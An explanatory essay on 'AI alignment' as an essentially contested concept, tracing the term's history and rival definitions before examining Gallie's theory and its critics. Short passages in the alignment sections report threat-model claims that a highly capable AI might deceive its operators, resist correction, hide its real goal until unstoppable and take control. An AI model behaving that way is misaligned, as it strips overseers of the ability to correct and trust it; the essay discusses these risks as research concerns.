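# AI Alignment as an Essentially Contested Concept

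## What people mean by "AI alignment"

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in agreement with something outside them, such as a user's instructions, a developer's intentions or human values. Researchers call a system "aligned" when this effort has succeeded. The term came into use around 2014 among a small group who worried about future machines more intelligent than people. AI companies now apply it to the everyday work of making chatbots useful, and some critics of AI apply it to the technology's effects on public life. These groups disagree about what makes a system aligned. Alignment may be what philosophers call an "essentially contested concept", an idea whose meaning people dispute endlessly without any of them simply being confused.

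### What a model learns, and what it ought to match

Modern AI systems usually learn their behaviour from examples, rather than following rules that programmers write line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this method, called deep learning. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, or "weight". When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers choose the examples and the measure of success but not the weights, and they understand only poorly how the finished network arrives at its outputs.

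Language models are first trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be a fragment of a word) in text from the internet. This makes them good at continuing text, but not necessarily at helping users. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, did not follow instructions, so a user who wanted a translation had to write a text that would naturally continue with it. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, AI safety researcher David Krueger gives the example of a list that pairs "strawberry" and "orange" with their French names and ends in "apple", which GPT-3 could be expected to continue with "pomme".

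Next-word prediction is therefore a measurable proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the prediction objective "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following the user's instructions helpfully and safely. This criticism makes sense only if someone has specified what the model should match instead, which is the alignment target. In this paper the target is roughly what the user wants, but other writers choose other targets, and much of the disagreement about alignment begins with that choice.

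### Describing and evaluating

People use descriptive words, such as "rectangular" or "written in French", to say how things are, and two people who disagree over whether one applies can usually check. They use evaluative words, such as "unjust", to judge things as good or bad. Two people can agree on every clause of a law and every effect it has had and still disagree about whether it is unjust. Many words are both descriptive and evaluative. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) lists "kind", "courageous" and "cruel" among the evaluative terms that also carry a substantial amount of description. Philosophers call such terms "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones like "good" and "right".

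A mechanic who says that a car's wheels are aligned is describing them. The word can also be descriptive when people apply it to AI, provided that they name a clear enough target. For example, anyone who reads French can check whether a chatbot's answers are aligned with an instruction to reply in French. But people often call a model "aligned" without saying what it is aligned with, and they mean it as a recommendation. The hearer learns that the model matches something worth matching, but may not learn what that something is.

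Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The technical part of the problem is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values or principles to build in. More data cannot settle the normative part, because people may be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe. A developer who wants a system to learn values from human behaviour must still decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to exclude sociopaths, for example. The two parts also affect each other, since an engineer's choice of method may favour one view of ethics over another. Gabriel suggests that a system trained to maximise a numerical reward may be easier to align with moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, than with theories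 in which rights cannot be overridden for a greater total good.

### How the word travelled

The concern behind AI alignment predates the term. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in an essay of November 2014, according to the chronology in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. It is unclear who coined the term. A contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell, who said it was someone else.

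On 23 December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced a research agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), uses "aligned" for a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". Soares and Fallenstein reason that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system far more intelligent than people would, by default, have an incentive to take resources that people are using, to deceive its operators and to resist attempts to correct it. They derive three tasks from this: to design an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their inevitable early mistakes. The definition is evaluative,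 since nobody can apply it without a view of what is beneficial. Even then, Russell and MIRI understood the word somewhat differently.

Later definitions were narrower. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the word for a system that is trying to do what its user wants, which he called "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, similarly described the problem as creating agents that behave as the user intends. Neither definition requires the system to be smarter than people, so both could apply to the language models that arrived soon afterwards.

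The decisive step was InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a "reward model" to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

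Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this procedure had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model through the written guidelines, as did those of OpenAI's customers through the prompts.

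Alignment had become something that a company could measure and sell. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger recalls that other AI researchers went almost overnight from seeing the field's problems as nonsense to making them a central part of their work. As the word spread, many researchers came to use it more loosely, to mean only getting language models to do what we want, which Krueger distinguishes from getting them to want to do it. A translation program that fails because it knows too little Welsh is misaligned in the first sense but may be aligned in the second. The word also came to cover more techniques. InstructGPT altered a model that had already learned to predict text, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports better alignment from adding synthetic data to that first stage of learning, as a complement to later training.

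### Aligned with what?

Gabriel's paper sets out six possible targets for alignment, in terms of one person and one artificial agent. Each later target addresses a defect in an earlier one.

| Target | The agent does… | A difficulty that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I instruct it to do | It may take me too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
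| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | My intentions may be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | People choose things that hurt them, and people with few opportunities learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to harm others |
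| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Somebody must decide which values, and whose |

Suppose a man with a gambling habit asks an AI assistant to find him a new betting site. An assistant aligned with his instructions finds one. An assistant aligned with his intentions finds one that pays out winnings, since he plainly meant that too. His revealed preferences point to more betting, because he spends his evenings gambling. His informed preferences might not, if a clear view of his losses would make him want to stop. More betting is almost certainly against his interests. If the assistant is aligned with values, what it should do depends on how much weight those values give to an adult's freedom to ruin himself.

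An observer could in principle find out the first three targets by studying the man. The fourth requires correcting what he actually wants, and Gabriel notes that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. The last two require an account of what is good for him, or of what is right. So "aligned" becomes more evaluative further down the table. The top rows also involve evaluation, because a company that decides its product should simply follow instructions has made a judgment about what the product ought to do.

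Gabriel prefers principles that combine several of these elements and that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which repeats the list, observes that existing efforts instead rely heavily on preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. Ouyang and colleagues also discuss the list and explain that they chose the user's inferred intention "for simplicity".

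### Three ideals

The items on Gabriel's list differ in what a system should be aligned to, but they all take the thing being aligned to be a single agent. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that people who use the term often differ on what is being aligned too. Alignment is a relation between two things, so any definition has to specify both. The paper distinguishes three ideals of alignment by how they specify these two things, but doesn't claim that there are no others.

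The first ideal is task reliability. A system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. The standard is the developers' intentions, applied to behaviour they can measure locally, such as answers to test prompts. Jha and colleagues place InstructGPT in this category, along with work on making models invent fewer facts. Incompetence counts as misalignment under this ideal, but not in Christiano's sense of the word.

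The second ideal, social judiciousness, concerns AI systems as people deploy them, together with the institutions and habits around them. The standard is some norm external to the developer, such as fairness or social cohesion. A system is misaligned if, in use, its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers intended, but makes its users addicted or polarised, meets the first ideal and fails this one. InstructGPT is another example. Because it was better at following instructions, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size when Ouyang and colleagues instructed it to be as biased as possible.

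The third ideal, takeover avoidance, descends directly from the 2014 agenda. It concerns the optimisation target of a future system at or beyond human level, meaning the state of the world that the system works to bring about, which may differ from the one its developers specified. Alignment requires that pursuing this target does not lead the system to take control from people. Jha and colleagues define misalignment here as optimising for undesirable effects in the real world. Read literally, that would also cover the click-maximising recommender, so the third ideal differs from the second mainly in being restricted to very capable future systems. The restriction also matters in practice, because such a system might have reason to hide its real target until nobody could stop it, and good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of alignment.

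Jha and colleagues conclude that "AI alignment" is polysemous, meaning that it has several related senses. Each group could make its sense clear by adding an adjective, as Christiano did with "intent". But Jha and colleagues also argue that the ideals compete. Research that makes models state fewer falsehoods serves the first ideal and often the second. To someone concerned with takeover, the same research may look harmful unless it comes with specific safeguards, since it may also make a model more capable and more aware of its situation, and so better at deceiving its overseers. New labels would not resolve that disagreement, because the parties would still have to decide which research to fund and which systems deserve the praise that "aligned" conveys.

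In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that no definition ends disputes over certain evaluative concepts, such as art and democracy, even though the people disputing them are not confused. If alignment is one of these concepts, searching for the one correct definition is a mistake. If it is not, the field has spent more than a decade arguing over a word it could have replaced with three separate terms.

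## Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956) began *Essentially Contested Concepts* by contrasting two kinds of disagreement. When two people disagree about the statement "This picture is painted in oils", they mean the same thing by "oils", so they can settle the matter by examining the paint to see whether the artist used oils or, say, tempera. "This picture is a work of art" can start an argument about how anyone ought to use the term "work of art". Gallie asked what a philosopher could do about such a term.

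Gallie found three ways in the history of philosophy to respond to a dispute over a term's meaning. A philosopher might discover a meaning that everyone could accept from then on. He might propose a meaning that the parties would adopt because they preferred conformity to more quarrelling. Or he might explain why people were bound to contest the term, much as Immanuel Kant argued that reason inevitably runs into contradictions when it asks whether the world had a beginning. Gallie himself explains why people contest certain terms, and he applies his explanation to art, democracy, social justice and religion.

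Disputes over the proper use of "democracy" persist even though anyone can see that different parties use the word for different purposes, which ought to end the disputes. Each party still insists that its own use is the proper one, and offers arguments and evidence for this. In practical life, people usually attribute such a deadlock to a clash of interests or tastes, and treat the arguments as excuses. When philosophers argue endlessly over a word like "substance", observers suspect a metaphysical affliction. Gallie accepts that some disputes have these causes, but maintains that others are "perfectly genuine", meaning that respectable arguments sustain them even though no argument can settle them. He calls a concept essentially contested if its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use.

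### A championship without points or judges

Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary sport. In an ordinary league, the team with the most points at the end of the season holds the title of "the champions" for a year, however badly it plays in the meantime. In Gallie's sport, each team has its own style, and the title belongs to the team that plays best rather than the one that scores most, although a team needs some successes to show what its style can do. There are no seasons, so another team may take the lead at any time.

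There are no judges either. Each team has a core of loyal supporters, and it may win over "floating" supporters by the quality of its play or by the noise and persuasive comments of its fans. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may agree that it is the effective champion. But supporters of the other teams still call their own side "the champions", perhaps adding that they mean the true or moral champions. They keep trying to convert people because they believe their team plays best, not just because they want to be in the majority. The teams are therefore competing both for the title and over the standard for awarding it.

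The game resembles skittles, a form of bowling. A spectator can judge a throw by its speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. Every throw has a direction as well as a speed, but a team can concentrate on speed, and its fans can talk as if nothing else mattered. In a doctoral thesis titled *Essentially Contested Concepts*, like Gallie's paper, Pennanen (2021) calls three of the teams the Speed Demons, the Sharpshooters and the Curve Kings.

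Pennanen reports that the political philosopher Gerald Gaus objected to using sport as a model for reasoned disagreement, since fans support a team just because it is theirs, whereas people reach their views about justice by reasoning. The comparison works better with well-informed football fans who agree on who won every match but still argue about which team has been the greatest. They appeal to evidence, and one may occasionally change another's mind.

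### The five defining conditions

Gallie derives five conditions from the example. Condition I requires the concept to be appraisive, meaning that people who apply it credit something with a valued achievement. Calling a team "the champions", for instance, is a way of praising it. Condition II requires this achievement to be internally complex, even though people value it as a whole. Good bowling, for example, combines qualities such as speed, direction and spin.

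Condition III requires the achievement to be variously describable, so that people can rank its parts in different orders of importance. A fan can put speed before direction, or direction before speed, without contradicting herself. Condition IV requires the achievement to be "open", meaning that changing circumstances may modify it considerably in ways that nobody can predict or prescribe. Fans of the Speed Demons may say that their team has shown what speed bowling really is when the alley suits fast bowling, and what speed can do when everything is against it when the alley does not. Nobody could have known beforehand which performance would do more for the team's claim to the title.

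Condition V requires each party to recognise that others contest its use of the concept, and to have at least some appreciation of the criteria that the others apply. Using an essentially contested concept means using it against other uses, or in Gallie's words "both aggressively and defensively". A fan who had never heard of anyone judging a bowler by anything except speed could still praise her team as the champions, but her use of the word would not meet this condition.

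Gallie notes that conditions III and IV could also be stated as faults. The concept is ambiguous at first, because a speaker and a hearer may have different rankings in mind. It is also persistently vague, because a person's proper use of it in one situation does not reliably predict their proper use of it in the next. On Gallie's account, both features result from the kind of achievement the concept is about.

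### Why the first four are necessary

In a footnote, Gallie outlines an argument that a concept must meet all of conditions I to IV. He begins with something complex and variously describable (conditions II and III), and supposes that people only want to record facts about it. A museum could catalogue its stones by weight and then by colour, or the other way round. Unless the curators had some special evidence or method in mind, it would be absurd to insist that only one catalogue was correct. It is no longer absurd to insist on one description when people are describing an achievement, because someone who wants to persuade others about what is good may have a definite reason to put one feature first. Gallie therefore thinks that the concept must be appraisive (condition I).

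People might still stop contesting a concept that met these three conditions if experience showed that one ranking was more persuasive to everybody. This could happen, for instance, if fast bowling looked magnificent on every alley and in every light. Openness (condition IV) prevents this, because new circumstances may reveal hidden virtues in any team's play.

Gallie then considers whether openness makes appraisiveness unnecessary. It would do so only if some concept were complex, variously describable and open but not appraisive, and he suspects that nobody will find one. If he is right, any concept that meets conditions II to IV also meets condition I. According to Pennanen, the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen understands Gallie this way. Gallie also takes conditions II and III for granted in the footnote. Elsewhere in the paper he declines to argue for condition II, saying only that the complexity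 of all worthwhile achievements seems to him as certain as anything about values can be.

### Contested or merely confused?

A confused term can meet all five conditions. People sometimes argue for years about a slogan before somebody notices that it stands for two different ideas, neither of which anyone needed to contest. Gallie imagines a critic who says that one team in the championship is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, that both may be succeeding, and that they are deluded in thinking they are playing the same game. "AI alignment" is open to the same criticism if the three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish share only a name.

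A fan may be deluded in believing that her team is better than the others at the same game, so it does not answer the critic to say that she must believe this when she calls her team "the champions". Gallie concedes that the critic's request is fair, but he takes it as a request to say when people are justified in continuing to use such a concept. He thinks the definition can stay as it is, so he keeps conditions I to V as the definition and adds two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from those that are "radically confused".

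Condition VI is that the concept derives from an exemplar whose authority all its users acknowledge. In the championship, this might be a famous team of the past, or a succession of teams, whose play everyone accepts as the way to play the game. Because that play was complex, later admirers valued different features of it. The Speed Demons concentrated on its speed and the Sharpshooters on its accuracy, and each team can point to facts suggesting that it carries on the original way of playing. Followers of an exemplar try to achieve the same thing again as fully as their own circumstances allow, which is different from copying it. No general principle can determine which team has done this best, since each has faced different difficulties and exploited different advantages.

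Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, regards the exemplar as the centre of Gallie's theory and illustrates it with Christianity in the United States. Some Christians find the essence of their religion in self-reliance, personal responsibility and punishment, and others find it in charity, forgiveness and tolerance. Taking two different names would not settle their dispute, because each group claims to be the true heir of a single tradition, which includes the Bible and the life of Jesus. Evnine holds that at most one group can be the heir.

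Bowker and Atkinson's recent paper *When I say … essentially contested concept* applies Gallie's idea to the "professionalism" that medical schools try to teach. An older account of professionalism stresses detachment, autonomy and self-regulation, while a newer one stresses collaboration, transparency and accountability to society. Here too, both sides claim the same ancestor, the physician William Osler. Bowker and Atkinson contrast this dispute with vagueness, which people can cure by being more precise, and with confusion, which they can resolve by analysis. They argue that legislating one correct definition of professionalism would impoverish the concept.

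Condition VII is that competition between the rival users plausibly sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible. The Speed Demons might never have bowled so fast if they had not been trying to win supporters from the Sharpshooters, who improved their accuracy for a similar reason. This gives all the rival users a reason to go on using the word "champions" in their own ways, but it does not justify either team's claim to be the best. If it did, the concept would no longer be essentially contested.

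Gallie compares this with the view that science progresses through competition between hypotheses. Scientists, however, generally agree on methods for choosing between hypotheses, even if they have never fully written them down, and most theories eventually suffer a "knock-out", which an essentially contested concept never does.

The relation between the two sets of conditions is not entirely clear. Evnine points out that, in the version of the paper in his 1964 book, Gallie treats conditions I to V as sufficient to explain what an essentially contested concept is, then admits that they do not distinguish one from a confused concept, as a sufficient definition presumably would. Pennanen removes much of the difficulty by suggesting that conditions I to IV describe a kind of concept, condition V describes how people use it, and conditions VI and VII describe the circumstances in which they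 can keep doing so. On this division, whether a dispute is confused depends partly on its history and effects, which nobody can discover by examining the concept alone.

### Gallie's real examples

Gallie admits that none of his real examples fits the conditions perfectly. He asks only whether their contested character does much to explain how people argue about them. "A Christian life" comes closest to meeting the conditions, but he doubts whether the others guarantee rivalry between users (condition V), since a religion could have remained united. They do make rivalry extremely likely, and after centuries of dominant churches and dissenting sects, he thinks rivalry is now part of Christianity. Art is a difficult case for condition VI because there have been several independent artistic traditions. Gallie replies that in any intelligent discussion of art, it is fairly easy to see which tradition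 the speakers have in mind.

Gallie examines democracy in the most detail. He focuses on people's use of the word to express approval of the demand for greater equality that has inspired revolts, constitutions and party programmes. This use is more basic than the ones he sets aside, which occur in arguments about whether a particular country is democratic in practice and in theories about which institutions produce democratic results.

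| Condition | How Gallie applies it to democracy |
|---|---|
| I. Appraisive | Apart from efficiency and security, the main question about any major policy has become whether it is democratic |
| II. Internally complex | Democracy includes the power to choose governments, equal access to office, and participation in political life |
| III. Variously describable | People rank these features in different orders |
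| IV. Open | People raise or lower their democratic targets as circumstances change |
| V. Aggressive and defensive use | The general use of the word consists of rival uses, each of which its supporters maintain against the others |
| VI. Acknowledged exemplar | The rivals claim the authority of a long tradition of struggles against inequality; many movements say that the French Revolution inspired them |
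| VII. Plausibly improved by competition | Gallie leaves this undecided |

The three features under condition II correspond to three accounts of what democracy primarily means: the power of a majority of citizens to choose and remove governments; the equal opportunity of all citizens, whatever their race, creed or sex, to reach positions of political leadership; and the continuous participation of citizens in political life at every level. Equality of opportunity and participation both come in degrees, so people can easily disagree about how much weight to give them. The power to remove a government seems different because many people in the West regard it as an absolute requirement.

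Gallie thinks that people who believe democracy requires competing parties and elections for replacing the government are confused. A society with a great deal of equality and participation might have a government that responded to public opinion without either. He mentions churches that have neither but consider themselves democratic. He argues that people in the West have correctly seen how democracy took root in their own countries but have mistaken this historical truth for a universal one, which must seem irrelevant to most Asians and Africans.

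This argument is less neutral than the rest of Gallie's account. Supporters of competitive elections are a party to the dispute, and they claim that elections are indispensable to democracy, not just that they rank highly. Gallie has to reject that claim to show that democracy meets condition III. If they are right, people can still contest the other features of democracy, but every ranking must include elections.

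Social justice seems to have only two rankings. In one, justice means that people receive what they merit. In the other, it means that people cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and distribute them to everyone who cooperates. Gallie associates these with liberalism and socialism, but finds both in any morality worthy of the name. Parents, for example, encourage a child to show what he can do on one occasion and to help the family on another.

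### How an argument can move a waverer

Gallie argues that someone can have a good reason for changing sides even if no principle can determine who uses a concept best. The objection to this rests on the idea that an argument is rational only if it could eventually convince everyone. Gallie replies that people do not normally apply this test when they judge whether someone is justified. He expects critics to call his paper a betrayal of reason, and answers that their idea of reason may suit science but leaves out the reasoning that makes religious, political and artistic discussion possible.

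He then describes what he calls the "logic of conversion". Suppose the style of the Sharpshooters lies between those of the Speed Demons and the Curve Kings. One supporter of the Sharpshooters is wavering, since he already sees some merit in fast bowling. The Speed Demons then give a brilliant performance, or one of their fans makes a shrewd comment, and the waverer realises more fully how well they are carrying on the exemplar's way of playing and changes sides. The same performance slightly shakes the more committed supporters of the Sharpshooters, who now expect their own team to respond with something as good. Fans of the Curve Kings, whose style is further away, at least take notice.

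All these people can recognise that the performance counts in favour of the Speed Demons, but only the waverer finds it decisive. Gallie considers the waverer's conversion justified, given what he knew before and his reasons for supporting the Sharpshooters. Not every change of mind is justified in this way, so we can distinguish a reasonable conversion from a purely emotional or sinister one. Pennanen reads Gallie as holding that a conversion is justified only if those who remain unconvinced can also recognise some force in the argument behind it.

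The same thing could happen in a dispute about democracy. A woman might value elections most but have some sympathy for direct participation. After seeing the residents of her town settle its budget at public meetings, she may conclude that she had always admired the democratic tradition for its self-government. Her neighbour may still put elections first but admit that the council ought to consult people more often.

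Gallie accepts that the conversion would not be justified if the waverer could withhold support from every side indefinitely. But life often requires people to commit, and someone who waits for a conclusive argument may lose the chance to contribute at all. Gallie therefore compares conversion to other one-off decisions, which can be more or less rational even when no rule determines the answer.

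Some moral philosophers of Gallie's time held that people in a moral dispute could really argue only about the empirical facts, and that any remaining disagreement was a difference of attitude. Gallie agrees that differences of attitude lie behind these disputes, and that it may take psychology or social history to explain why speed appeals to one group and accuracy to another. But the waverer comes to see that a performance has brought out more clearly something he already valued in the exemplar, and this is not simply a fact that every observer must acknowledge.

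This account assumes that the teams' styles can be placed along a line at measurable distances from each other, which Pennanen finds artificial. In politics, two people may be close on elections but far apart on equality, and it is then hard to say which of them an argument should affect more. Gallie's example shows that a person can rationally change sides without a universal standard, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular person's change was rational.

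### What happens if everyone knows

Condition V requires that a user of an essentially contested concept know she has opponents. She can know this without recognising that having opponents is an essential part of using the concept, and that she should not expect them to disappear. Gallie asks how recognising this ought to affect the way people argue.

Gallie hopes that people who recognize a concept as essentially contested will treat rival uses of it as a permanent source of potentially valuable criticism. People who dismiss their opponents as perverse or insane often underestimate them, so arguments should improve when they stop, which would itself be a reason to let the competition continue. Pennanen notes that in the 1964 version, Gallie adds that moderates on the different sides could agree on what the real issue is, while refusing to listen to the fanatics.

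A person can accept that a concept is essentially contested without giving up her own view of it. Pennanen sees no inconsistency in arguing for one use while accepting that nobody can establish it as the best once and for all. Gallie says that there is no general principle for choosing between rival uses, but this does not imply that they are all equally good. Teachers can also act on a concept that they recognise as contested. Bowker and Atkinson accept that medical schools must still decide whether a trainee is competent, and recommend that the schools state their working idea of competence openly, keep it open to revision and do not pretend that it is free of value judgements.

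Gallie also sees a danger in people learning that they will never convert all their opponents by argument. As long as they believe they eventually can, they have a reason to keep talking. Once they learn otherwise, they may decide to "cut the cackle" and exterminate their opponents instead.

Gallie gives three replies to this objection. First, he says that spokesmen for reason have always brought danger as well as light, so his theory is no worse than others in this respect. Second, he thinks the objection gives too much credit to people who will reason only if they can expect total victory, since evil men would rather eliminate their opponents today than convert them tomorrow. Third, recognising that a concept is contested might cause suppression but would not justify it, so he considers this possibility irrelevant to his analysis. Pennanen asks why bad consequences should be irrelevant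 when Gallie counts good ones, such as better arguments, in favour of continued competition. Gallie can fairly say that his theory does not license persecution, but if the value of a contest depends on what it produces, as condition VII implies, persecution has to count against it.

### When the contest costs too much

Gallie does apply this kind of reckoning when he discusses condition VII directly. He calls his defence of continued use "conditional in the extreme", and says the facts of a particular case may rule it out at once. The rivalry might prevent the activity the concept is meant to encourage, for example if the skittles teams quarrelled so much about style that nobody could play. Even in better cases, it is usually very hard to tell whether competition has developed the exemplar's achievement as far as circumstances allowed.

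Competition may also improve the achievement but do too much harm in the process. Gallie admits that sport is an unusually favourable example, since its main result is harmless athletic skills. He asks the reader to imagine that players and supporters ruin themselves by neglecting their proper business, or that the championship divides them into savagely hostile political camps. They would then have good reason to stop competing for the title, even if the bowling were better than ever.

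Gallie thinks rivalry between uses of the word "democracy" might lead to the best possible development of the democratic tradition, or might inflame conflicts between groups and nations that already have plenty of other causes. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and he says that making such predictions is not the job of political philosophy. By his account, democracy clearly meets the five defining conditions, but whether people are justified in continuing to dispute the word depends on how the dispute affects them.

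## Objections to the idea of essential contestedness

Gallie admitted that his own examples fit his conditions imperfectly. Later critics argued that no concept could meet those conditions, either because the idea of essential contestedness is incoherent or because a dispute about a word proves nothing about the concept it expresses. Supporters have answered most of these objections, but usually by giving up part of what Gallie claimed.

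### What "essentially" means

Both sides in the dispute over Florida's votes in the 2000 US presidential election claimed to be defending the rule of law. Florida's secretary of state, who was also a co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign, certified Bush as the winner. Her critics thought that letting a partisan decide undermined the rule of law, while her supporters thought she upheld it by using discretion the law gave her. Some commentators saw the repeated lawsuits as the rule of law in action, but James Baker, speaking for the Bush side, said that if the rule of law was to prevail, "the lawyers must go home".

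In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks whether "the rule of law" still means anything when people use it in such contrary ways. The political theorist Judith Shklar had suggested that ideological abuse and overuse had emptied the phrase of meaning. Waldron replies that its meaning was never clear. Aristotle wrote that the law should settle as many matters as possible in advance, but also that in hard cases it should settle only who decides, and jurists have drawn opposite lessons from him ever since.

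Waldron thinks Gallie's idea explains this history, but he first has to separate it from looser uses of the label. In a database of legal writing, he found authors applying "essentially contested" to 43 different things, including bankruptcy, motherhood and sustainable development. Many meant only that people argue fiercely about the term and show no sign of stopping. On Waldron's reading, "essentially" means that the disagreement extends to the concept's central cases. Two people who disagree about whether a bluish-green scarf is green will still agree that grass is, but people disagree about even the central cases of democracy. Some regard the United States as the clearest example, while others say it is not a good one, because few people vote, judges can overrule legislatures, and the poorest citizens have little real power.

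Disagreement about central cases does not by itself make a concept essentially contested, since two people who use a word for unrelated things will also disagree about them. Waldron therefore adds that the concept must be evaluative and complex, and that the people who disagree must all be trying to capture an ideal that they sense but cannot state without taking sides. In his 2021 chapter *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, he stresses that calling a concept essentially contested is not a criticism of it.

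Waldron has also proposed two stronger readings of "essentially", which Kenneth Ehrenberg (2011) describes in *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept*. The dispute is either part of what the term means or what makes the term useful. According to Pennanen, the philosopher Leslie Green similarly holds that if people stopped arguing about such a concept, we should suspect that they had lost the concept rather than settled the matter. This seems too strong, since a country could agree about democracy for a generation and still know what democracy was.

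### Whether a history of dispute proves anything

The political theorist Terence Ball argues that it is a fallacy to infer from centuries of argument about freedom that people must continue to argue about it. In his view, past disputes, however many, show only that there have been disputes, so we can conclude at most that freedom is a "contingently contested" concept.

Clarke (1979), in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts*, separates two claims that writers often treat as one. Calling a concept contested reports or predicts a dispute about it, while calling it contestable means that the concept itself contains a conflict of ideas that could produce a dispute, even if it never does. Gallie made both claims in one sentence, writing that the proper use of such a concept is by its nature contestable and will "as a rule" be actually contested, but he did not explain how they are connected.

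Actual dispute over a concept is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be essentially contestable. Ehrenberg imagines people disputing whether the CN Tower in Toronto is a building. He expects that most of them would stop once somebody spelled out the criteria for being a building, because few people care deeply what those criteria are. Conversely, if a government forbids discussion of what "justice" means, there may be no open dispute about it, yet the concept remains as contestable as before.

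This distinction allows a reply to Ball. Pennanen points out that neither Gallie nor anyone else he knows of infers that a concept is contestable just because people have contested it. Gallie starts with features of the concept, such as its complexity, and uses them to explain why people have contested it. The political scientist Ruth Zimmerling adds that Ball's objection resembles the philosophical doubt about whether past experience ever justifies a prediction, which is a strange doubt to raise about concepts in particular. She suggests that Gallie and his followers mean only that certain concepts are "especially contest-prone", which is weaker than saying they must be contested. Ball later accepted the philosopher Andrew Mason's amendment that political concepts are essentially contestable but only contingently contested.

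Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, distinguishes essentially contestable concepts from essentially contested ones. A concept is essentially contestable if it is evaluative, complex, open and describable in various ways. It is essentially contested if people are also arguing over it. A broad consensus or an authoritative court may prevent argument over a contestable concept for years. Michael Freeden, a theorist of ideology, calls fixing a concept's meaning in this way "decontestation".

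The definition makes the thesis more plausible but harder to refute, since a period of agreement no longer counts against the thesis. Defenders of the thesis therefore need a reason other than the historical record to expect the argument to start again.

### Whether the rivals share a subject

Suppose two people disagree about whether a country is democratic. If they mean the same thing by "democratic", they seem to have a standard that could settle the question. Otherwise, they seem to be using one word in two ways rather than disagreeing. According to Pennanen's *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, any difference between the rival uses large enough to cause the dispute would also seem to make them uses of different concepts.

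The political philosopher John Gray suspected a fault in the idea of "a contest which cannot by its nature be won or lost". If no use of the concept can be established as correct, he could not see what the parties were disagreeing about. Gallie's answer was that they share an exemplar, but critics have challenged this for opposite reasons. Ernest Gellner complained that Gallie wrote as if a perfectly definite version of each concept lay hidden in "some Platonic heaven", and asked whether such a version would not end the discussion. Mark Criley doubted that sharing an exemplar is enough for people to share a concept.

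In *The incoherence of essentially contested concepts*, Daniel Harris argues that Gallie's requirements undermine each other. Gallie requires each party to appreciate the criteria the others use, and all of them to accept the authority of one exemplar. Harris contends that parties who met both requirements would have no persistent disagreement, have enough common ground to resolve it, or each have to hold contradictory positions.

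Harris assumes that whatever gives people a common subject must also settle their dispute. But two historians can accept the same documents about the French Revolution and still disagree about what it achieved. An exemplar likewise supplies evidence but doesn't determine how much each part of it should count. A person can also appreciate a rival's criterion without contradicting herself, since she can give it some weight but less than the rival does. Harris would be right if the exemplar came with its own ranking of features, or if each side thought the other's ranking was just as good as its own.

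Waldron offers another reply, which doesn't rely on the exemplar. There may never have been a society in which laws ruled instead of people, but for some 2,500 years people have wondered how to bring one about. He therefore calls the rule of law a "solution-concept", the concept of a solution to a problem that we are not sure how to solve. The judge Antonin Scalia wanted clear written rules that leave judges little discretion, while the economist Friedrich Hayek trusted norms that emerge gradually more than laws that legislators design. Their views are rivals because both men were answering the same question, even though they disagreed about whose power the law most needed to restrain.

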